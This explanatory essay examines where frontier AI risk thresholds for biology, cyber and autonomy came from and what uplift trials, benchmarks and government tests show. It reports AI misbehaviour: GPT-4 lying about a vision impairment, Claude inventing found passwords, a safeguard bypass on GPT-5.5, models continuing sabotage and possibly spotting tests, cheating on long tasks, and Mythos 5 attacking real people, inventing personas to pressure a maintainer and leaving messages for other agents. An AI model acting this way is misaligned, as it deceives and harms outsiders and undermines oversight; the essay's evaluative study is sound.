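Anthropic's concern also predated the June paper. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, had been working with AI developers since that February, according to a written statement to the US Senate by its founder, Rocco Casagrande. Anthropic had approached the firm to red-team its models, which means deliberately trying to get dangerous answers from them. The client for this work was therefore an AI company rather than a philanthropic donor. Gryphon's specialists wrote several dozen questions about critical knowledge and ran controlled experiments.

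Anthropic summarised the results in July 2023 in *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*. Over six months, biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its model through a private connection without the usual monitoring. They found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though not often in most areas. Larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology more than the internet alone could. It thought the effect was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and might become a real danger in two to three years.

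Dario Amodei told Congress much the same that month. He said some steps towards a weapon required knowledge that people couldn't find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI could supply part of it, "incompletely and unreliably".

Two months later, Anthropic made biological misuse one of the two routes to its ASL-3 safeguards. It had therefore based that threshold on tests of its own model, but outsiders couldn't see the data. Gryphon's expertise continued to play a part through Deloitte, which bought Gryphon's business in 2024 and graded the plans in Anthropic's 2025 uplift trial.

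### 1a3orn's critique

In November 2023, a blogger known as 1a3orn examined this evidence in *Propaganda or Science*. 1a3orn followed up every citation about biological risk in a GovAI paper, which argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. The post proposed two tests: whether the model provides information that people couldn't easily get elsewhere, and whether a lack of information is what stops people from making bioweapons. If some other obstacle accounts for 99.9% of the difficulty, a perfect chatbot removes only 0.1%.

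The classroom exercise failed the first test because it had no comparison group of students doing the same task with only a search engine. 1a3orn thought most of the alarming answers were easy to find on Google. The hackathon had the same flaw. Its organisers argued that chatbots make even public knowledge easier to use, and 1a3orn replied that the same argument would apply to search engines and printed journals. 1a3orn considered the Anthropic results the best evidence, but they were a company's summary of secret data.

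1a3orn then looked at who had paid for the research. Two of the people who wrote the classroom paper worked for SecureBio, which had received about $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had also given at least $5 million to GovAI and $77,000 to the person who wrote another paper in the chain. 1a3orn suggested that Open Philanthropy had either sincerely paid for experiments that turned out to be badly designed, or "got what they paid for", meaning studies just good enough to cite in support of a ban. 1a3orn seemed to think the truth might be somewhere in between.

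The critique was right that the hackathon study lacked a search-only comparison group. One co-author agreed that such a group would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had considered one and decided against it. The co-author also agreed that the paper didn't show that current models increased the risk. But the team stood by its warning about future models, arguing that a chatbot is more like a cheap private tutor than a library. The co-author asked whether sceptics would bet that AI would make almost no difference to ordinary biology research over the next three to ten years, and said that if they wouldn't, they needed to explain why weapons would be different.

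In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, a SecureBio employee pointed out that biosecurity researchers often can't publish their best evidence because it could help an attacker, and admitted that this also makes the researchers' mistakes hard to correct. 1a3orn answered that people who want laws based on secret information have to be "absolutely above reproach" in their public reasoning and funding. That standard seems fair, and the early papers didn't meet it.

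The charge that Open Philanthropy had ordered these results was weaker. Another commenter, who worked for an organisation it funded, could remember only one project it had asked them to do, a set of case studies on standards for Holden Karnofsky. The commenter also noted that 1a3orn had approvingly cited a researcher for the opposite view, that knowledge isn't the main obstacle, and that Open Philanthropy had funded the institute that employed this researcher. Several people objected that the GovAI paper was about future models and didn't say existing ones were too risky to release. 1a3orn conceded that this distinction deserved more attention, but thought the paper still slid from distant dangers to present-day policies.

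The critique also circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader of *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism* wrote that the allegation against Open Philanthropy mattered more than the dispute over the science, and that people shouldn't stay silent about it.

### Two controlled studies, January 2024

Three months after 1a3orn's post, Mouton and colleagues published the final results of the RAND study, which did include an internet-only group. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. Three extra teams with different skills brought the total to 45 people, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon.

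Eight experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for its biology and its practical operation. The researchers combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, so good logistics did less to offset very poor biology than they would in a simple average. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a combined score of √(1.25 × 4.50) ≈ 2.37, compared with a simple average of 2.88.

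Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and those without one averaged 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. All the plans had serious flaws. The researchers concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models available in summer 2023.

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. A rough calculation from its published statistics gives a margin of error of about one point either way, so chatbots could have improved the plans by around 0.8 points without the study detecting it. Each team's skills seemed to matter more than the chatbot. A team experienced in getting round safeguards scored highest, but mainly because its members read the scientific literature carefully. Many of the other teams struggled because their chatbot refused to answer. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought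 RAND had overstated its result by announcing that chatbots didn't increase the risk of an attack, when it had only tested planning.

RAND paid for the work with "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations". It didn't name the supporters, but by then Open Philanthropy had given it millions of dollars for biosecurity and technology policy. Despite that money and Gryphon's involvement, RAND reported a result that weakened the case for alarm. Someone who had helped spread the earlier warnings in the movement's newsletter then publicised the finding in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, because it seemed important to "boost this negative result".

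The same month, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The study recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use GPT-4. The experts in that half had access to a version that would answer dangerous questions directly. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive.

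Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues reviewed the research to date in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024). They found much of it speculative or weak in its methods, and concluded that the models of the time didn't pose an immediate risk.

### Was Anthropic's warning discredited?

Sacks said on All-In that a Claude output had been discredited, but it is hard to identify which one he meant. He dated it to three years before the podcast, which would be 2022, before Anthropic had released Claude. The closest match is the warning that Anthropic and Amodei gave in July 2023.

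For that warning, Anthropic summarised what its experts had found but kept the details secret. Outsiders had no specific example to disprove, and Sacks could fairly have called the warning unverified. 1a3orn, who was looking hard for weaknesses, complained about the secrecy but still counted the warning as "more than zero evidence".

He may have been thinking of the classroom exercise, which was poor evidence but wasn't Anthropic's, or of the RAND study. RAND's result doesn't contradict what Anthropic said about the 2023 models, since Anthropic had also described their effect as small.

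The dates also count against Sacks's claim that the warning led to the Bletchley Park summit. The British government announced the summit on 7 June 2023, about seven weeks before Anthropic published its findings. Rishi Sunak had met Amodei and other AI executives in May, so a private warning may have played some part.

Sacks has a better case that the danger wasn't imminent. Anthropic had predicted that it might become real in two to three years, between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Several tests from that period help check the prediction.

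### Models overtake experts on paper

In March 2025, Anthropic reported in *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had given novices some uplift in a small controlled study. Even the best plan by a participant using the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Biodefense experts who put questions to the model reached mixed conclusions.

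SecureBio and its partners released the Virology Capabilities Test that April. It has 322 questions, some with images. Virologists with internet access scored 22% on average on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. It did better than 94% of the virologists, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026).

SecureBio has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, mostly for other projects. Its test is much more informative than the classroom exercise because it compares models with human experts. But it measures only what a model knows, and a beginner might not think to ask the right question or recognise a wrong answer.

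Anthropic's next evidence came from the bioweapon-planning trial that Deloitte graded. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that people with the model scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the 25% average for those with only the internet. Anthropic paid for the trial and interpreted the results itself. It switched on its ASL-3 safeguards that May, shortly before Sacks's podcast appearance.

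A bad result was expensive for Anthropic because the company then had to build and run the safeguards. This makes it harder to argue that Anthropic exaggerated for profit, although it also benefits from a reputation for caution.

In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. They relied on example conversations with newer models rather than a trial with an internet-only group, so their paper has some of the weakness that 1a3orn found in the early work. RAND has therefore published both a well-known null result and a direct claim of danger, by different authors using different methods and models.

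In an appeal to donors, since republished under its new name, Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy overstated the evidence from 2025. It wrote that GPT-5 had reached OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical misuse, but OpenAI had treated the model as High as a precaution, and said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Open Philanthropy also cited a survey of experts and skilled forecasters, who estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would increase fivefold by 2028 if AI matched top virologists on certain tests. Models reached some of those scores within months, but the scores alone couldn't confirm the predicted increase in risk.

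### Do beginners do better in a real laboratory?

Until 2026 there was very little evidence on practical work. One of the few studies, at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory, had ten participants. It found signs of improvement with a chatbot, but they were not statistically significant.

Hong, Kleinman, Mathiowetz and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience up to eight weeks to learn and complete a series of biology tasks that stood in for the skills needed to make a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to select a favorable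 result afterwards.

On the main measure, 5.2% of people with AI (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it (about five). The difference was far from statistically significant.

Because almost everyone failed, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on its main measure. Other results slightly favoured AI. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, reports that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62 times. The trial is therefore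 good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

The trial's abstract lists no funder. But the person who wrote METR's account helped run the trial, and GovAI, which Open Philanthropy has long funded, presents the paper on its website. So people close to the network that Sacks describes helped produce and publish the strongest evidence against a large uplift for beginners.

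A second study from February 2026 helps to locate the gap between performance on paper and in practice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners computer-based questions and coding problems, including some from the Virology Capabilities Test. Access to AI raised their average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On one virology test that required long answers, AI made no significant difference.

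| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 12 main teams of three | Plan an attack | 3.30 out of 9 with AI, 3.52 without |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Answer questions about creating a threat | AI added 0.88 points out of 10 for experts, 0.25 for students |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Plan how to acquire a weapon | 63% with AI, 25% without |
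| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Beginners | Answer biology questions on a computer | Over 17% with AI, about 5% without |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 beginners | Complete laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |

The trials used different models and tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But together they support using 1a3orn's second test, whether information is the main obstacle. By 2025, AI could give beginners much of the information they lacked, but most still couldn't do the laboratory work.

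The forecasters also seem to care more about practical results than about test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future version of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. In the earlier survey, forecasters had predicted a fivefold increase in risk from high scores on virology questions. The two surveys asked different questions, but it is odd that a written test would imply a bigger increase in risk than success in a laboratory. The forecasters' predictions also moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's estimates.

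Beginners may be the wrong people to study. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argued that AI will make trained people dangerous first, because they already have the practical skills. Anthropic found some support for this in a 2026 exercise with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 for their plans, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, though no plan was fully workable. This was another written test, so it doesn't show how much AI helps experts in the laboratory.

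### Karnofsky's admission

On 24 February 2026, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months after Anthropic decided it could no longer show the risk was low, "we still lack compelling evidence that it is high either". This was despite a lot of effort and a well-resourced randomised trial whose results were still to come. He didn't name the trial, but it probably wasn't Active Site's, which had published its results by 19 February.

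This concession is important because he helped promote the if-then approach. In 2023, he and METR assumed that tests would show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that a model would cross early enough for companies to avoid serious risk but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act.

Anthropic treated uncertainty about the risk as a reason for safeguards. If the risk was in fact low, it spent a great deal on protection it didn't need, and its classifiers blocked some harmless questions. But if the risk was high, waiting for proof would have let people use the model for months without them. Karnofsky admits that proof is lacking, which weakens the claim that the danger was established in 2025. It doesn't show that Anthropic broke its own rule, which required it to act once it could no longer exclude the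 danger.

The Active Site trial can't settle whether Anthropic was right to conclude in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 abilities, because the trial's participants used models more than a year older.

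## Where did the cyber and autonomy thresholds come from, and has testing supported them?

The fear behind the cyber thresholds came from the military, intelligence agencies and security researchers, decades before effective altruism existed. Open Philanthropy's clearest contribution was funding a widely used test. The movement had much more influence on the autonomy thresholds. People also worried about losing control of intelligent machines long before effective altruism, but the team that became METR did the most to turn that worry into tests.

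Tests now support the claims about what models can do in both areas. Models can carry out long simulated attacks on company networks and finish programming tasks that take an expert about a week. In July 2026, one model attacked real people during a British government test. There is much less evidence on whether a model would try to escape human control for its own ends, or on how likely a catastrophe is.

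### Worms and hacking machines

In November 1988 a graduate student released a self-copying program, or worm, that disabled thousands of computers, commonly estimated at about a tenth of the internet. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded by funding the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. METR's 2023 scenario of an AI model that spreads like a worm traces back to that episode.

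DARPA also worked on automated hacking. In 2016 it held a contest in which seven machines, without human help, looked for flaws in software, repaired their own copies and attacked their opponents' copies. The team that built the winning machine received $2 million.

People close to effective altruism joined this discussion fairly early. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report, warned that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper and easier to aim. Some of its 26 authors came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre with strong ties to the movement. Others came from OpenAI and from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that is clearly not part of Sacks's network.

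OpenAI set one of the first cyber thresholds in December 2023. A model reached the High level if it could find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a whole attack from a detailed plan. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with two levels, one for a model that could fully automate attacks on poorly defended organisations and one for a model that could help an amateur carry out a severe attack. Between those two dates, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years.

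Anthropic, the developer with the closest ties to effective altruism, still has no cyber threshold. It tested some hacking skills in 2023 as part of its autonomy testing, and a year later it listed cyber operations as needing further investigation. If donors had been pressing companies to adopt cyber thresholds, Anthropic would have been the most likely to adopt one.

### What Cybench added

Stanford University researchers released Cybench, a hacking benchmark that Coefficient Giving says it supported, in August 2024. It has 40 tasks from four professional competitions. In each task, a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, so a program can check the answer. The researchers measured difficulty by how long the fastest human team had taken, which ranged from a few minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, the best models of the time solved no task that had taken the fastest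 team more than 11 minutes.

Open Philanthropy had little room to influence the scores, because other people had written the tasks for human competitors and scoring depends only on whether a model finds the text. The British and American governments' AI institutes used the same 40 tasks when they tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. o1 solved 45% of them, while the best earlier model in their comparison solved 35%.

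The benchmark soon became too easy. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve essentially all of Cybench given enough attempts. Cybench helped companies evaluate their models for about a year and a half, but it is of little use for evaluating today's models.

### Simulated attacks on whole networks

Harder tests use a cyber range, a simulated network that an AI agent must get through over many steps. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of export controls on AI, the NCSC reported in March 2026 that over eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in an attack on a realistic company network to completing more than half of it.

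The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most prominent results of this kind. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as a step up from earlier models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. AISI estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

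According to the technology company Tech Jacks Solutions, AISI reported in May that a Mythos model had completed the corporate-network attack in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten in April, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three. Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in about three of ten attempts. The rise from three to six could be luck, since each figure comes from only ten attempts, but luck couldn't explain AISI's longer-term finding that cyber ability doubled about every 4.7 months.

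AISI warned in April that its cyber ranges lacked the active defenders a real company would have. A model that succeeds on them could break into a weakly protected network, but the result doesn't show that it could break into a bank's network.

AISI has some ties to the network that critics describe, since Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had helped found GovAI and then worked at OpenAI. But the British government pays for its tests, and researchers elsewhere have reached similar conclusions. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from a lab that calls itself "Eastern-rooted", found that leading models could already complete a meaningful share of realistic attack tasks, including some that involved flaws the researchers hadn't planted. A second team's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests whether models can attack on their own in 32 environments.

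### Real attacks and real flaws

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Claude also made things up, for instance claiming to have found passwords that didn't work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for anyone else to check the account.

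This is stronger evidence than anything available for bioweapons because it comes from a real attack. But the attackers were professionals who might have managed without Claude by using more resources, so we can infer little about amateurs from the case.

Models have also found many previously unknown flaws in real software. In the 2025 final of a second DARPA contest, the competitors' AI systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, as well as 18 that nobody had planted. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

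Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning level set below the company's cyber threshold. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It called this a precaution, as it had for biology with GPT-5, and said it lacked definitive proof that the model met the threshold. Six months later, OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for a newer model.

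A High rating is supposed to trigger safeguards, but those have had problems too. Transformer reported that AISI's experts took six hours to find a way past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that worked for nearly any request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version.

The ability behind the cyber thresholds is now well established, but how much harm it will cause is harder to predict. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, as Andreessen recommended in 2023. If the manufacturer of an operating system finds a flaw before criminals do, it can issue a repair, but much still depends on how quickly people install it.

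### Loss of control before effective altruism

Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect intelligent machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that a machine too fast to interrupt might pursue the purpose people had given it instead of the one they wanted. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which would in turn design even better ones. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic's threshold for automated research is based on much the same worry.

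These fears predate effective altruism, which began in 2009, but the movement adopted and developed them. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought that argument to a large audience. Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute, where Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, also worked. Open Philanthropy later gave the institute millions of dollars.

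Open Philanthropy's own staff also worked on the intelligence explosion. In June 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher there, published an economic model of how fast AI would advance once it could do much of the work of AI research. The model came out a few months before the first safety frameworks and addresses the same danger as the later thresholds for automated research. No one has shown that the companies based their thresholds on it, but the critics could reasonably cite it and mostly haven't.

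### ARC Evals tests GPT-4

According to Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* (2026), Beth Barnes left OpenAI to build a standard way of measuring what AI systems could do on their own. She started ARC Evals inside Paul Christiano's research centre. Barnes and Christiano were close to effective altruism, but both had worked at OpenAI, whose model they tested first.

OpenAI gave ARC Evals early access to GPT-4 for testing and described the results when it released the model in March 2023. The team connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself. The team then tested it on parts of a larger plan to survive without its developer, such as setting up a language model on a new server or getting people to do small jobs. They found it "ineffective" at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

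The best-known moment of the test involved a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. A researcher had been operating the website for GPT-4 and had helped it along, so the exchange shows that the model would lie to finish a task, but not that it could have got that far alone. Even so, people often retell the story as proof that the model could scheme on its own.

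The test had other weaknesses. ARC Evals didn't have the final version of GPT-4 and couldn't give the model extra training for the tasks. It had also signed a confidentiality agreement, and nobody had promised that the results would affect the release. METR later asked people not to describe the exercise as an audit.

A few months later, the team published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. Megan Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents and tested them on 12 tasks that a model would need to be able to do to survive and spread on its own, an ability they called autonomous replication and adaptation. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers added that their tests couldn't rule out this ability in near-future models.

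Andreessen asked in June 2023 what the testable hypothesis was. By then ARC Evals had tested one, and the model had not shown the dangerous capability. That result counts against the idea that these testers were paid to find danger, though it also let OpenAI release its product.

### From self-copying to automated research

ARC Evals visibly influenced the first autonomy thresholds. It helped with Anthropic's five test tasks, and Google DeepMind's first autonomy level was for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented computers.

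Anthropic dropped that threshold in October 2024. It turned its self-replication test into a checkpoint that would prompt further study, and set new thresholds for automating AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely at Anthropic. In April 2025 OpenAI likewise replaced "model autonomy" with "AI self-improvement". A model now reached the High threshold if having it was like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI moved self-replication to a list of dangers that needed more research.

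These two policies have largely dropped the part of the autonomy threshold that most clearly came from ARC Evals. The companies chose replacements that they could compare with their own daily work, though these still resemble Good's argument and Davidson's model. The autonomy threshold has stronger roots in effective altruism than the biology or cyber thresholds do, but by 2025 the companies were adapting the idea to their own needs.

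Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists another update to the threshold for automated research among the policy changes since the previous report. Frequent changes make it hard to tell whether models are getting closer to a fixed danger level.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, is best known for a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then try each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%.

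One way to write the curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and b is 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Then p is 1/(1 + 1) = 50% for a 12-hour task, 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80% for a 3-hour task, and 1/(1 + 4) = 20% for a 48-hour task.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, and an AI agent usually finishes much faster than a person. It also averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

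Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). METR first estimated about 14.5 hours, then corrected a statistical mistake. Metavert gives a doubling time of about 129 days for models since 2023, with a plausible range of 104 to 158. At that rate, horizons grow about sevenfold in a year (2^(365/129) ≈ 7.1).

By then METR was running out of hard tasks, and it warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, with longer tasks included, GPT-6 Astra could finish work that takes a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling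 roughly every 3.6 months.

Three years earlier, agents in Kinniment's first study had struggled with almost every task. The increase in ability is among the best-supported facts in this dispute, and it doesn't depend on one choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its new estimates for 14 models mostly stayed within the old margins of error.

It is less clear what the numbers mean outside the tests. METR's tasks have precise instructions and answers that a computer can check, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. The people it timed were also new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so an experienced employee would often be quicker. According to Metavert, a review found that at least 16% of the runs first counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours involved some kind of cheating.

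Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious problem for forecasters who treat the chart as a guide to real research, but less of a problem for METR, which doesn't claim that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do a day of an employee's work.

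The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. If automated research needs good judgement about what to study, these results suggest that models can't yet replace a research team, though they could still speed one up a great deal.

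### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR tried to measure the speed-up directly in a pilot study, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight working hours to make a training program run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. That is a large gain between two models released a few months apart, but it comes from a single task with a clear score, the kind of task AI does best.

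Other evidence is self-reported. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a digest of METR's posts, describes an early 2026 survey in which 349 technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. But in a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

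METR has also spent much of 2026 checking Anthropic's claims. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research in a catastrophic way was low. METR (2026) concluded in May that the company's report didn't adequately support this. In August, Anthropic kept the rating at "low" but with less confidence, partly because its best task-based tests had become too easy to be informative (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

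METR agreed with the August rating, though it wasn't sure that the models were still below the threshold. It said that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic said it made its redactions to avoid helping its competitors. Outsiders have few numbers and must rely on METR's and Anthropic's judgement.

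### Would models act against their developers?

A model's ability to work alone is dangerous only if the model uses it against people's wishes, either on its own or because someone tells it to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined "rogue deployments", in which AI agents would run inside a company without its permission. The companies could decide which of their confidential information METR published, but they had no editorial control.

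METR found that the agents of the time could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but couldn't have made it hard to shut down, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-generated summary. METR and the companies had 44 incidents of misbehaviour to draw on. They left out subtler ways agents might weaken human control.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". That reason is not very reassuring, since METR's other work shows capability rising quickly. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't.

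METR has repeatedly agreed that the risk is low, but it has also repeatedly called Anthropic's arguments inadequate. These findings don't fit neatly with the suspicion that METR wants to spread alarm or the suspicion that it wants to protect Anthropic.

Government testers at AISI also looked for deliberate sabotage and found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to undermine safety research. But when a sabotage attempt was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as Opus 4.6. AISI couldn't rule out that the models behaved well because they identified the scenarios as likely tests.

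### The July 2026 incident

The clearest case of a model harming people's interests on its own initiative occurred during a cyber test. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models through a hacking challenge 122 times. It left the internet connected and the developers' cyber safeguards off to see the most the models could do. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

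Nearly all of these actions came from Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being alert.

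AISI's mistakes contributed to the agents' misbehavior. The challenge was very hard, and in some runs faulty instructions made it look impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The software developer Simon Willison called attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and no safeguards. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

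In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often described its targets as characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), all at AISI, tested whether this was an honest mistake. Long-running agents work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person, then let the model continue in a simulation where it could do no damage.

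After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would hurt a real person and break the rules, but it attacked anyway. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. The model's bad arguments always favoured the conclusion that let it continue, and it made more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers think the motive was probably just to finish the task, though they admit their evidence is indirect.

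If they are right, the incident is closer to Wiener's warning than to an AI trying to escape. Mythos 5 pursued the purpose it had been given and harmed strangers in the process. No agent tried to break out of AISI's test environment or attack its systems. But one left messages and accounts online for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. That is a small step towards the self-sustaining AI that ARC Evals had in mind in 2023, though the purpose was still to win the challenge.

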